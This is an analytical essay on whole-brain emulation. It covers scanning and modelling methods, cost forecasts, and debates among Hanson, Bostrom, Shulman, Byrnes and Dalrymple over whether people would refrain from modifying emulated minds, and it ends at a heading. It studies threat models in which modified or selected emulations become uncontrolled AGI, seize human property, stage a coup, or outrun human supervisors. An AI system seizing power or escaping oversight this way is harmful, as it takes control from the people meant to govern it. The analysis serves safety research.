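# Whole-brain emulation: whether dangerous experiments would be restrained, and whether secrecy could help

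## Brain emulation and the three disputes about its safety

A whole-brain emulation is a computer program that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person or animal would. Some writers call it an upload, or an "em". Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's, but a small research field studies the idea. People have long argued about its safety because an emulated person would be software, and anyone who has software can copy it, run it faster and edit it.

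Much of the vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They propose scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. An emulation reproduces the original's results by going through the same internal steps, whereas a simulation only has to reproduce the results. Suppose a system in state x(t) receives an input I, moves to the state x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces an output O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, from the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the first if its own rule for moving between states is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic,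 so no copy would track its original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore require only that the emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the fullest recent survey of the field, illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if someone asks it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none.

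### Scanning and functionalization

Building an emulation involves two tasks, the first of which is scanning a brain. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

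A connectome is like a circuit diagram without the component values, so it can't be run as it is. To run it, modellers must give each neuron an equation with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a synapse or how quickly a cell recovers after firing. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), even one digital neuron with a few synapses has at least hundreds of these numbers, and detailed models often have millions. Electron microscopy reveals very little about the chemistry that determines them. The second job, functionalization, is to work out the rules by which neurons compute and change. Researchers mostly do this by recording living brains and adjusting the numbers until the model's activity matches the recordings.

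The worm *C. elegans* is the standard example of the gap between mapping a brain and emulating it. Biologists published a map of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm. The best recordings capture about half the neurons for minutes at a time. The map can also be misleading. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because some chemical messengers travel outside the synapses.

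The part of functionalization that matters most for what follows is plasticity, the set of lasting changes in neurons and synapses that make learning and memory possible. A model of a person's brain without plasticity could react to what it sees, and might keep something in mind for as long as the neural activity lasts, but it could not store a new memory or learn a skill after the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore include full plasticity, including the growth and pruning of connections, in their minimum requirements for an emulation. Plasticity is also hard to measure, because these changes can unfold over days or years and the recordings are so short.

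Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the builders would need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organized as it is or how intelligence comes out of it. This depends on what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail the finer workings stop mattering. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that this level lies somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation is infeasible if there is no such level.

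Some critics think the whole idea is confused. Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, the text of a talk given in Vienna in February 2026, puts the chance of uploading a mind at "basically zero" because, it argues, advocates mistake an abstract description for the concrete thing. That may be right about minds, but most of the safety questions are about behaviour. A program that plans and does research as a person would is just as useful, or as dangerous, even if it has no mind. The objection is more relevant to whether experimenters would feel any need to hold back.

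### Brain-like AGI and modified minds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Brain-like AGI is AGI that uses the brain's learning methods but copies no particular person. An emulation is made from a scan of a person's brain and starts with that person's memories, habits and moral values. Brain-like AGI needs no scan, and it would start out more or less blank, learn from its own experience, and have whatever goals its builders gave it, on purpose or by accident.

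Today's language models are neither. Engineers train them largely on text, and Schons points out that they differ from brains in what counts as a neuron, how the units connect and their dynamics. He compares them to aeroplanes, which fly without feathers. He also told the Allen Institute, for *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, that language models are brain simulators "in a sense", though this mostly reflects a looser use of "simulator".

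Between a scan and brain-like AGI lies reverse-engineering the brain: learning what each part computes and why, as opposed to copying it neuron by neuron. Success at this for some parts would give a partial brain emulation, meaning a program, or just the knowledge needed to write one, that reproduces some of what makes brains intelligent without reproducing a whole person. (Sandberg and Bostrom use the phrase more narrowly, for a working copy of a subsystem such as the retina.)

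Modification is any deliberate change to an emulated mind. It comes in four kinds:

- Editing the structure, for instance by cutting the connections that make a person tired or hesitant.
- Enlarging the mind, say by adding a few billion neurons to the cortex and letting them wire themselves in.
- Replacing its drives. An experimenter might take out the wish for company and put in a craving to finish assigned work.
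- Running many variants and keeping the preferred ones: a thousand copies, each with small random changes, of which the ten best programmers survive to seed the next thousand.

The last kind calls for no understanding of the brain. It needs a score and enough computers.

### How far the technology has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten for the worm and two for the adult fruit fly, one of a female brain and one of a male central nervous system. Since that survey, two maps that cover the fly's nerve cord as well as its brain have appeared in journals. *Nature* published the first, with some 160,000 neurons, on 8 June 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. The male map, with over 166,000 neurons, followed in *Cell*, and the group behind it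 is now working on two small transparent fish, according to Libertad Digital's *Recrean el mapa de las 166.000 neuronas de la mosca* (2026). The largest dense reconstruction in mice covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and contains about 120,000 of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. A reconstruction of a similar volume of human cortex contains some 16,000 identified cells, of which people had fully checked 104 when the survey appeared.

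Models of whole nervous systems are cruder than their neuron counts suggest. BAAIWorm, a 2024 worm model, runs 136 neurons in a simulated body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl toward a chemical. The same year, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated a whole fly brain from its wiring. When they fed sugar signals into its taste neurons, the resulting activity reasonably matched recordings from real flies. But Schons notes that most of the virtual brain was inactive and that the model did not learn. A more ambitious fly demonstration followed in March 2026. Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons, the human number, on 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain time and ran at 1/120 of real speed. The researchers had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan a million times coarser than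 the width of a cell, so the run tested the hardware but revealed very little about any particular person's brain.

A lack of data limits brain emulation far more than a lack of computing power does. No one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The field is also small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring fields.

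The cost of mapping neurons is falling. Mapping the first worm cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons, a physician who led the 2025 survey, is more hopeful than this figure would suggest because of two developments. Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human proofreading roughly eightyfold, and a method that swells brain tissue with a polymer lets researchers use ordinary light microscopes instead of electron microscopes.

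Schons's forecast depends on someone first emulating an animal with under a million neurons, which he thinks possible within three to eight years for roughly $100 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the survey's own summary, gives a cost in the low hundreds of millions. If that first step succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation for about $1 billion in the 2030s and the first human emulation for tens of billions by the late 2040s. He says his error bars are high. The costs could easily be ten times greater, and the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more. At the far end of that range, the first human emulation would arrive in the 2090s and cost hundreds of billions. He seems to assume further price cuts even in his central estimate for a human, because elsewhere in the same essay he puts the first human connectome alone at around $100 billion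 at current equipment costs.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, with nobody's memories or personality, because researchers would have to pool data from many individuals to cover a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom would class this as a "species generic" emulation, one step short of an individual one. The difference matters a lot for safety, because the main reason to trust an emulated person is that we know the person. A generic human brain has no track record and is uncomfortably close to brain-like AGI.

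### Restraint, duration and secrecy

The technical literature on brain emulation mostly does not discuss its risks, and the disputes about safety have developed elsewhere. The Oxford workshop set social consequences and ethics aside, and both Schons and the 2025 survey treat them as out of scope.

The dispute about restraint is over whether people would hold back from modifying emulated human minds. An unmodified emulation of a decent, well-known person comes with decades of evidence about how that person behaves. Once someone has enlarged the emulation or replaced its motivations, that evidence no longer applies, and nobody can predict how the new mind will use its abilities. Optimists can point to ordinary revulsion, existing rules on human experiments, and the emulated people themselves, who may refuse. But an experimenter who ruins a copy can load the backup and try again, and the reward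 for success might be a workforce of better-than-human researchers. Restraint also has to hold everywhere, because a moratorium on such research fails if one capable group ignores it.

The dispute about duration concerns the emulation-first period, when emulated people run but no other AGI exists. Some hope that trustworthy human minds, running fast and in many copies, would use this period to work out how to build AI safely. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that one can copy a brain without understanding it, the period might last a good while. But it could be shorter, because functionalization has to deliver the rules of plasticity, which are a large part of the brain's learning method. Once an emulation runs, researchers can also pause it, read any neuron, change one thing and run it again, which is a far better way to study a brain than any laboratory now has. Many people in the field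 want this. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* lists reverse-engineering "evolution's solutions to hard computational problems" among the reasons to fund the work. The period may never begin if AGI of some other kind comes first, and a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, discusses that question of timing.

Another dispute is whether secrecy could help. Researchers in the field now share their work by habit. The fly map in *Nature* is free online, and anyone can reuse the data and code from the 2025 survey. Openness lets outsiders check the work and makes it harder for one company or government to become the sole owner of emulated people, but it also makes every method available to the people who would do the most harm with it. The field has only a few hundred people, so it could perhaps still become more secretive. Commercial investment may make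 it so anyway, since Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that firms would invest without some prospect of owning the results.

These three questions are hard to answer separately. If the methods are public, anyone who can afford the computers can run an emulation and modify it, so restraint has to hold among all of them, whereas under secrecy it might have to hold only inside one project. Modification can also end the emulation-first period. If someone enlarges an emulated mind, gives it new drives and breeds it through a few hundred rounds of selection, the result is an AGI built on a brain's learning methods rather than a copy of the person whose brain was scanned. Its makers may have built it without understanding how it works.

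## Hanson's and Bostrom's forecasts of a world with emulated people

Much of the argument about what emulated people would do to the world goes back to two books. The more detailed is *The Age of Em* (2016), in which Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumes cheap brain emulation and works out the consequences with textbook economics. He expects it within about a century and before any other human-level AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, discussed emulation much more briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014) and doubted that it would come first. Both expect that something else would follow a world of emulated people, probably soon.

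In Hanson's scenario, firms scan the people who are best at the available jobs, train one copy and then run it a million times. By the time they have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, competition has pushed wages down to no more than about four times what the computers cost. Billions of emulated people, whom he calls "ems", work long hours in a few dense cities, while biological humans live off their investments.

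### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson explained brain emulation to the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, by comparing it with moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer could watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same. Or she could write an emulator, which makes the new computer look like the old one to the software, so she wouldn't need to understand the software. Hanson thinks a brain could be emulated in the same way, using detailed scans, a signal-processing model for each kind of cell and cheap computers.

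*8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* quotes at length the book's argument that cell models would be enough. The book argues that brains evolved to process signals robustly and efficiently, so the physical variables that carry the signals should be fairly well insulated from everything else going on in a cell. Artificial ears and eyes already work because signals there are insulated in the same way. Cells are small and run on ordinary chemistry, so biologists should learn how each type transforms its signals "within a millennium at the most". Since a brain's signal processing is the sum of what its cells do, anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the brain, at a proportionally larger cost.

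The insulation step is the doubtful one. It is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. The worm experiments count somewhat against it, because signals often took routes outside the wiring. Steven Byrnes also objects in *8 examples* that modellers who don't know what a circuit is for can't tell what their model is missing. Hanson could answer that they should just add the missing chemistry to the cell models. That may be right, but then the argument shows only that copying without understanding is possible eventually, and gives no reason to expect it within a century or before someone has reverse-engineered the brain.

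### Small adjustments, no redesign

If engineers can copy a brain without understanding it, they may not know how to improve it once it runs. Hanson assumes that they could make only "a limited set of tweaks". The summary of *Variations*, a late chapter of the book, describes an initial burst of exploration, after which the range of workable tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value. If so, nobody would have to hold back from the dangerous redesigns, because they would mostly produce broken minds.

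He supports this with another software analogy. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, posted to a mailing list in June 2016, Hanson (2016) asked readers to imagine being given dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, only in the compiled form that machines run. Extracting a clean, general financial system from these would be very hard, and he thinks a brain is the same sort of mess. Rafal Smigrodzki replied that brains are modular and organize themselves from a small number of principles, which whole sciences describe. He pointed out that a brain-machine interface with a few hundred electrodes can already bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson answered that this one fact doesn't make the brain any more modular than most software, and that nobody knows whether its principles are few.

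Hanson is right that nobody knows, but an experimenter doesn't need a clean, general brain. Someone who adds neurons to an emulated cortex is relying on the existing learning rules, however tangled, and someone who runs random variants and keeps the best needs even less insight. Tom West, a reader commenting on a review of the book at Econlib (2016), could not imagine emulation arriving without a vastly better understanding of the brain's components, especially with so many emulated beings to experiment on. West also suggested removing self-awareness and keeping the intellect. Hanson replied only to that suggestion, saying that we know of no self-awareness part that one can cut out while the rest keeps working.

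In a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010), Hanson described the tweaks very differently. He predicted that investors would copy a few dozen people and select among "trillions of ways to tweak each em". The two descriptions can both be true. If engineers have 1,000 tweaks and apply five at a time, they have about eight trillion combinations to try, and an em economy would have enough copies to try them on. Hanson still expects almost all ems to stay near the range of human variation. Whether they would depends on how small tweaks add up, and no one has data on that.

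### A year or two of calendar time

The era "may only last for a year or two", according to the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters, "after which something even stranger may follow". Hanson bases this on past economic growth. The population of human foragers doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming population every thousand years, and industrial output every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold at the first change and 67-fold at the second. A similar jump would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Each past era lasted for seven to ten doublings, and about ten doublings at this pace would take a year or two.

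His second argument comes from manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could reproduce itself in a week. If the other half took ten times as long, it would need five weeks. For the rest of the book he settles on a doubling time of one month. He concedes that the trend rests on a handful of data points and calls its predictions "clearly fantastic".

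Bryan Caplan, an economist generally favorable to Hanson's work, wrote the Econlib review and calls monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He argues that factories run into zoning, scarce minerals and regulators, and that slow biological people have to do any crucial task ems are bad at. In a later exchange, also on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming and before industry, when obstacles delayed the new era but did not stop it. He added that a city or nation that removed the obstacles to em growth might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that monthly doubling means overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks, and that a probability of one in a million would be generous.

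Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. His doubts are reasonable, but if he is right, the emulation-first period would last longer. At twice today's growth rate, the economy would take about 75 years to double ten times. As long as AI research keeps pace with the rest of the economy, slow growth would also delay whatever comes next.

A year or two can be a long time for an emulated person, who experiences calendar time multiplied by the speed at which the emulation runs. Hanson's typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so two calendar years give it 2,000 years of experience, and the month in which the economy doubles gives it 83 years, about the length of a long career. At five times human speed, the limit in one 2026 estimate, two calendar years give only ten years of experience, which is enough for a good research programme but hardly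 for the intellectual work of a whole civilization.

### Whether other AI would follow within hours

Some of Hanson's critics accept his forecast of fast growth but think the em era would be far shorter than he does. They expect ordinary AI, written by programmers or trained on data, to arrive a few hours after the first ems. In a reply on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson estimated that, at past rates of progress, ordinary AI would need two to four centuries to reach human level. Three centuries is twenty doublings of today's economy. If ems arrive halfway through, ten doublings remain, which the em economy would complete in ten months. If half of the em economy's growth came from making more ems, innovation would lag behind growth, and ordinary AI would need twenty more doublings instead of ten.

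The critics imagine a million researchers, each 100 times as good as the average, running at a million times human speed. That is a hundred billion times the effort of the thousand average researchers the field had before, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson replied that an em at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much to run, that nobody can pick researchers in advance who are so much better than average, and that most useful innovation doesn't come from formal research. He also wrote that where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress has grown more like the square root of their number.

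The square root alone would not keep the era from ending quickly. The square root of a hundred billion is about 316,000, and three centuries divided by 316,000 is a little over eight hours, roughly what the critics claimed. Cost matters more, because a million ems at a million times human speed cost as much as a billion ems at the typical speed. Hanson's mature em economy has many billions of ems running at the typical speed, so nobody could afford the project early in the era, but a large coalition might later.

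Byrnes and others suspect that ems would speed up AI by another route, because researchers could inspect an emulated brain in detail and vary it. Hanson doubted that this would even double the pace of AI research relative to other fields, again because people learn little from reading other people's tangled compiled code. Even if the pace did double, five doublings would still remain. The same analogy therefore supports both his claim that nobody can redesign ems and his claim that their era lasts, and both would lose this support if the analogy is wrong about brains.

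His starting assumption has also held up less well than his reasoning. When he wrote the post, he thought ordinary AI was centuries away, and a reader has since commented that the post "has aged badly". If ordinary AI is already close to human level when the first person is emulated, the economy will double only a few times before AI reaches that level, however fast the economy grows.

### Selection among copies

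Even if Hanson is right that nobody can redesign an emulated brain, a population of emulated people can change a great deal. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) examines how cheap copies of one person diverge and then deal with one another as a kind of relative. It argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman compared these groups to the social insects at an Oxford seminar in January 2010, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. As Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala summarize the argument, the advantage comes mostly from duplicating emulations and preserving the individuals with useful traits.

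Suppose that firms scan 1,000 people, and that one of them doesn't mind if a copy is deleted at the end of the working day. Employers like this, so in every round of copying they double that person's numbers relative to everyone else's. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 copies of the willing person for every 999 copies of the others combined. Every copy is still a faithful, unedited emulation of someone who was scanned, so a ban on editing emulated brains would not have prevented this.

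Hanson's scenario is full of such selection. When an em becomes depressed or lovesick, firms go back to a version saved before the trouble began instead of curing it. They test loyalty in simulations that the em can't tell from reality. Most ems at any moment are "spurs", copies that do a task of a few hours and then end or retire. The ones who do well ask "Do I want to remember this?" where most of us would ask whether we are about to die. Governments would have to limit copying to prevent this selection, and Hanson thinks that would take strong global coordination and surveillance that is hard to manage.

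Caplan asks why firms wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who never complain, and he expects the resulting ems to be so docile that they pose no serious threat to mankind. But they would be docile toward whoever owns them. If an owner wanted to enlarge a copy's cortex or take out its conscience, a docile em would help. Such experiments would then lose one of their few restraints, the possibility that the emulated people might refuse.

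Emulated people may not be free to refuse anyway. Caplan argues that terror works well on people who can't quit, even at complex tasks, citing the scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb in fear of execution. Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work, that the right comparison is with the few hundred most productive people alive today, and that most people in history were not slaves. The book adds that wages near subsistence would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. This is a fair point about ordinary labour, but it applies less to an experimenter who wants to study the copy's brain rather than profit from its work.

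Shulman suggests that superorganisms might override human values more easily than individuals could, but that their internal coordination could also help solve global coordination problems. For instance, a group whose members never defect for private gain would more easily keep an agreed moratorium on modification. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson treats Shulman's paper as an extra argument for a view he had long disputed, that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

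### Bostrom's two transitions

Bostrom doubts that an era of emulated people would begin. In a 2014 article for The Conversation, he granted that a good enough emulation would in principle keep all the beliefs, desires and personality of the original. But he expected the technology to produce a cruder emulation first, "a distorted human-ish mind", and he thought the work would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, a category that includes brain-like AGI, even earlier. In *Superintelligence* he calls this kind of link a coupling, meaning that advancing one technology also advances the other.

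He worries about the coupling because he considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three routes. It would be messier than AI that engineers design from scratch, so its makers would find it harder to give it the goals they want. It would also lack the compassion that an emulated person would have.

Suppose emulation does come first. Other AI would still arrive later, and it would probably be more powerful than any emulated person, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions where it might have faced one. Write q for the chance of catastrophe if ordinary AI comes first, e for the chance of catastrophe in the transition to emulated people, and a for the chance in the later transition to other AI. Emulation first is the safer order only if

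e + (1 − e)a < q.

If q is 20 percent and e is 5 percent (both invented numbers), a has to be below 15.8 percent. To break even, the emulated people would have to use their time to remove about a fifth of the danger from the second transition.

Nobody knows how large e might be, but Caplan's review contains a rough attempt to estimate it. He calculates that if each generation of ems has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything that humans own, the chance per calendar year is around 40 percent. This assumes about 100 generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, and with 25 years to a generation, there would be only 40, and the chance would be 18 percent over one year or 33 percent over two. The calculation also gives every generation the same risk, although a legal order that has lasted for 30 generations is probably safer than a new one. Hanson's argument for calm is that ems would depend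 on the same laws and financial institutions that protect human property, and that ems retire too. He told Caplan that he had offered only "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what happens after the first year or two. He doesn't address the 0.5 percent estimate, and a large part of the risk might come in those later years.

The case for a much smaller value of *a* comes mainly from Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk with Shulman. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports that the vast majority of participants in a workshop at the 2009 Singularity Summit thought emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. The poll was informal and the participants had come to an event about such technologies, so the result reflects what enthusiasts hoped. Salamon's own reasons are more useful. She argues that we already know a lot about human psychology, and could use it to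 choose whom to emulate and to design institutions that give them good incentives. Emulated people's speed and numbers would also help them monitor the less humanlike AI that comes later. But she doesn't think the world could stop at emulation, which she calls "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*.

How much emulated people could accomplish in the interval depends on the kind of work. Emulated mathematicians running at 1,000 times human speed could do centuries of theoretical work in a calendar year. But their computers would not speed up with them, so training a large AI system for three calendar months would take 250 years as they experience it. Hanson's point about diminishing returns also applies. If a million extra researchers hardly speed up the building of AI, they may hardly speed up the work of making it safe. In that case, the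 interval helps only if the emulated people put much more of their effort into safety than their rivals do.

Biological people would also lose control of events. A human supervisor who sleeps for eight hours misses 333 days of the ems' lives. If governments take two calendar years to negotiate a moratorium, the ems it is meant to restrain will have had 2,000 years to act freely. Running the ems at five times human speed would make supervision far easier but would also reduce the time they have to prepare.

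The coupling makes the choice even harder, because funding emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the total risk is 15 percent if emulation comes first, 20 percent if ordinary AI does and 30 percent if neuromorphic AI does. Then a push for emulation that would lead to either emulation or neuromorphic AI reduces the risk only if the chance of getting emulation first is above two in three. Bostrom thinks the work would probably lead to neuromorphic AI first, which puts that chance below one half.

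One could respond by slowing the underlying research, an option that Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a critical essay on Hanson's book, takes seriously. The essay expects the cleverer uploads to find a way to take all of biological people's income, a gloomier forecast than Hanson's. It sees a case for holding off on neuroscience and brain imaging until we know whether uploading is a good idea. But the same fields also serve medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection, and the essay concludes that for now these benefits probably outweigh the risks.

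## Byrnes's estimate of a couple of years, and the experiments behind it

In Hanson's forecast, the em era lasts only a year or two because the economy doubles every month. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces human motives, reaches a similar estimate without assuming anything about economic growth. He thinks that anyone who knows enough to emulate a brain also knows enough to build brain-like AGI, and that somebody soon would. He made most of this argument in April 2023, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, and gave the estimate that November in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*.

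### A copy to run and a copy to redesign

Byrnes imagines two forms the source code of a finished emulation might take. If nobody has reverse-engineered the brain, the code is a list of billions of entries. One entry might record that neuron 782384364 has certain properties and connects to neuron 935783951 through a certain type of synapse. If somebody has reverse-engineered the brain, the code looks like an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable learning algorithms and variables that have names like "value function". This program loads one person's memories, beliefs and desires from the scan as a huge database of numbers that nobody can read, but programmers can read the rest of the code.

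Suppose the enormous list reproduces a very smart and nice adult, and that changing random bits of it mostly just breaks it. Byrnes considers this "a pretty great situation" for safety. People could run many fast copies of this adult and let them take their time building safe AGI, but they couldn't do anything else with the program. With the readable version, people could do the same or start redesigning it. His examples are training a new mind whose cortex has ten times as many neurons, and replacing all the normal innate drives with a drive to maximize a share price.

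In Byrnes's theory, the cortex and a few other regions run large learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate drives, such as hunger or the wish for company. A mind with the larger cortex might learn far more than any human can, and with the share-price drive it would have no built-in reason to care about people. Byrnes describes training a new mind, in which the experimenter leaves out the scanned person's database and starts the learning algorithms blank, so the result is already brain-like AGI. Building it takes very little further research once the readable program exists.

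Byrnes is less worried about clever edits to an emulation than about its size. Replying to a commenter, he guessed that changing its motives, removing its sense of smell and making similar savings might yield less than ten times as much intelligence from the same computing power. On that estimate, a radically superhuman mind would need far more computing power.

### Restraint after publication

Byrnes expects people to "do all sorts of crazy experimentation" if a project publishes how the brain works. Many people would reply that we will leave the dangerous experiments alone, to which he answers, "What do you mean by 'we'?" He accepts that people might hold back inside a top-secret project with good internal controls.

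Byrnes doesn't say who these people would be, and they needn't be reckless. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a dialogue in which Sandberg and others discussed a rival plan. One commenter on it doubted that faster safety researchers would be enough and was counting on upgrading the emulations. Another guessed that a community of researchers without upgrades, given a hundred years, would settle on a plausible-sounding wrong answer and kill everyone. Byrnes's own list of uses for emulations includes deriving a safe superintelligence from modified ones. A few forum posts can't establish how scientists or governments would behave, but if even people who worry about AI see good reasons to modify an emulated mind, a general taboo looks unlikely.

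In *8 examples*, Byrnes estimates that a period with emulated people but no other brain-like AGI would last "at most a couple years", because keeping secrets for a long time is hard. He gives no calculation. He uses eight cases from biology to argue that emulation requires understanding the brain. It follows fairly directly from his picture of the readable program that the same understanding is enough for brain-like AGI. His claim that someone would build it once the method was public is a judgement about people, and it seems safe as long as many groups can afford the computers. The estimate depends almost entirely on guesses about how long the secret would keep and how long outsiders would need afterwards.

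Byrnes makes an exception for "weird possibilities" such as a coup by the uploads. He doesn't explain this, but emulated people who had seized power could presumably stop everyone else from building brain-like AGI. In April he had also allowed that emulation could come first if a perfectly secret project had unlimited time before any other AGI arrived. He thought in the same post that with much better brain mapping, effort and luck, emulation might lead by "at least" a year or two. His hopeful case is therefore nearly the same as his upper limit. He also doesn't expect language models to become AGI, and if he is wrong, the period may never begin.

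### Changing a program that nobody understands

The harmless version of the emulation is a thought experiment in which Byrnes stipulates that changes would break the program. A commenter on *8 examples* asked what would happen if another company bought the upload and tried to improve it without understanding it. A second commenter suspected that the program would not mostly break when changed. Byrnes replied only that he expects emulation to come through reverse-engineering, where nobody would have to change random bits.

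The commenters have a point. Although flipping random bits ruins most programs, the enormous list has labels in it, so someone could strengthen every synapse of one type with a single command. Psychiatric drugs do something a little like this to living brains, and doctors prescribe them without knowing in detail how the circuits work. Most such changes wouldn't make anyone cleverer, but an experimenter could try thousands and reload the original after each failure. An emulation that nobody understands would be harder to redesign, which would make it somewhat safer, but not as safe as the one Byrnes wishes for.

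The first of these commenters also suggested deliberately making an unreadable copy. An advanced AI would reverse-engineer the brain and scramble the emulation's code so that people could run it but not read it. The AI's owners would then delete the AI, which would keep the method from spreading if they really did delete it. But an AI that can reverse-engineer a human brain may well be AGI already, in which case there would be no period between emulation and AGI left to protect.

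### Dalrymple's crash programme

The best-developed plan for emulating a brain without reverse-engineering it comes from David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, who earlier led an international project on the nervous system of *C. elegans*. Dalrymple (2023) presented it at a Foresight Institute workshop in *Rethinking Uploading Given 10-Year AI Timelines*. He then defended it in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* against questions from Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an organizer who posts as jacobjacob. Dalrymple called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. Byrnes wrote his eight examples mainly in response.

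Dalrymple begins with the standard argument for ignoring most of what is in a brain cell. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster, too fast for chemicals to diffuse much further than the gap between two neurons. The rest of thinking must be electrical, and tissue can hold a voltage only across a membrane, so scanners can concentrate on membranes and synapses. He adds that knowing their shapes isn't enough, because proteins embedded in the membrane determine how a neuron responds, and he bets that at least dozens of very different kinds matter. He would swell the tissue, attach a fluorescent barcode to each kind of protein and photograph all of it.

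The human central nervous system takes up about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling it elevenfold in every direction makes that about 1.9 cubic metres, and one microscope images roughly 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres a second. Finishing in ten years would therefore take some 600,000 microscopes, which at $200,000 each would cost $120 billion. If a neuron's shape and position turned out to predict its proteins, 300 X-ray beamlines could do the imaging for $3 billion, assuming that engineers first make them ten times faster. jacobjacob mentioned 15 years and about $500 billion for the whole project.

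Researchers who don't know what a circuit is for also need a way to check whether their model is right. Dalrymple would use organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers would record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan predicts the recording. This answers part of Byrnes's objection, since the check doesn't require knowing what any circuit is for. But jacobjacob pointed out that an organoid doesn't do anything, whereas an uploaded worm could be tested on whether it remembers where it used to find food. Sandberg worried about "endless parameter-fiddling", in which a bad model of a floppy biological system fits the data well and nobody can tell what is missing.

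Dalrymple has also said many times that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter argued that such an emulation would be nearly useless for research. An emulated Ed Witten, the physicist, would know much more string theory than GPT-4 did, but he couldn't write groundbreaking new papers, because that takes weeks or months of building new knowledge on new knowledge. Another commenter thought that a mathematics champion scanned on the way into the exam room might still do well in the exam. Both could be right, but of these two kinds of work, only research would help much with an unsolved problem like making AGI safe.

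This makes Dalrymple's plan a weaker alternative than it looks. An emulation without plasticity comes closest to the harmless program in Byrnes's thought experiment, since adding neurons to its cortex achieves little if they can't learn. To make it useful, the builders would have to add the rules of learning, which are also what builders of brain-like AGI most want to know. Dalrymple doubted that even full plasticity would "save the world", and gave this as part of the reason he wasn't pursuing uploading.

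Cost might restrain people for a while. A commenter used Sandberg and Bostrom's hardware estimates to calculate that all the world's computers together could run fewer than 10,000 emulations at the level of individual neuron firings, and at most one at the next level of detail. Byrnes thinks a reverse-engineered emulation could be far cheaper, because programmers would rewrite the brain's algorithms to suit the chips instead of imitating each neuron. If he is right, reverse-engineering would make dangerous experiments possible and affordable.

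### Milk, nausea and a worm

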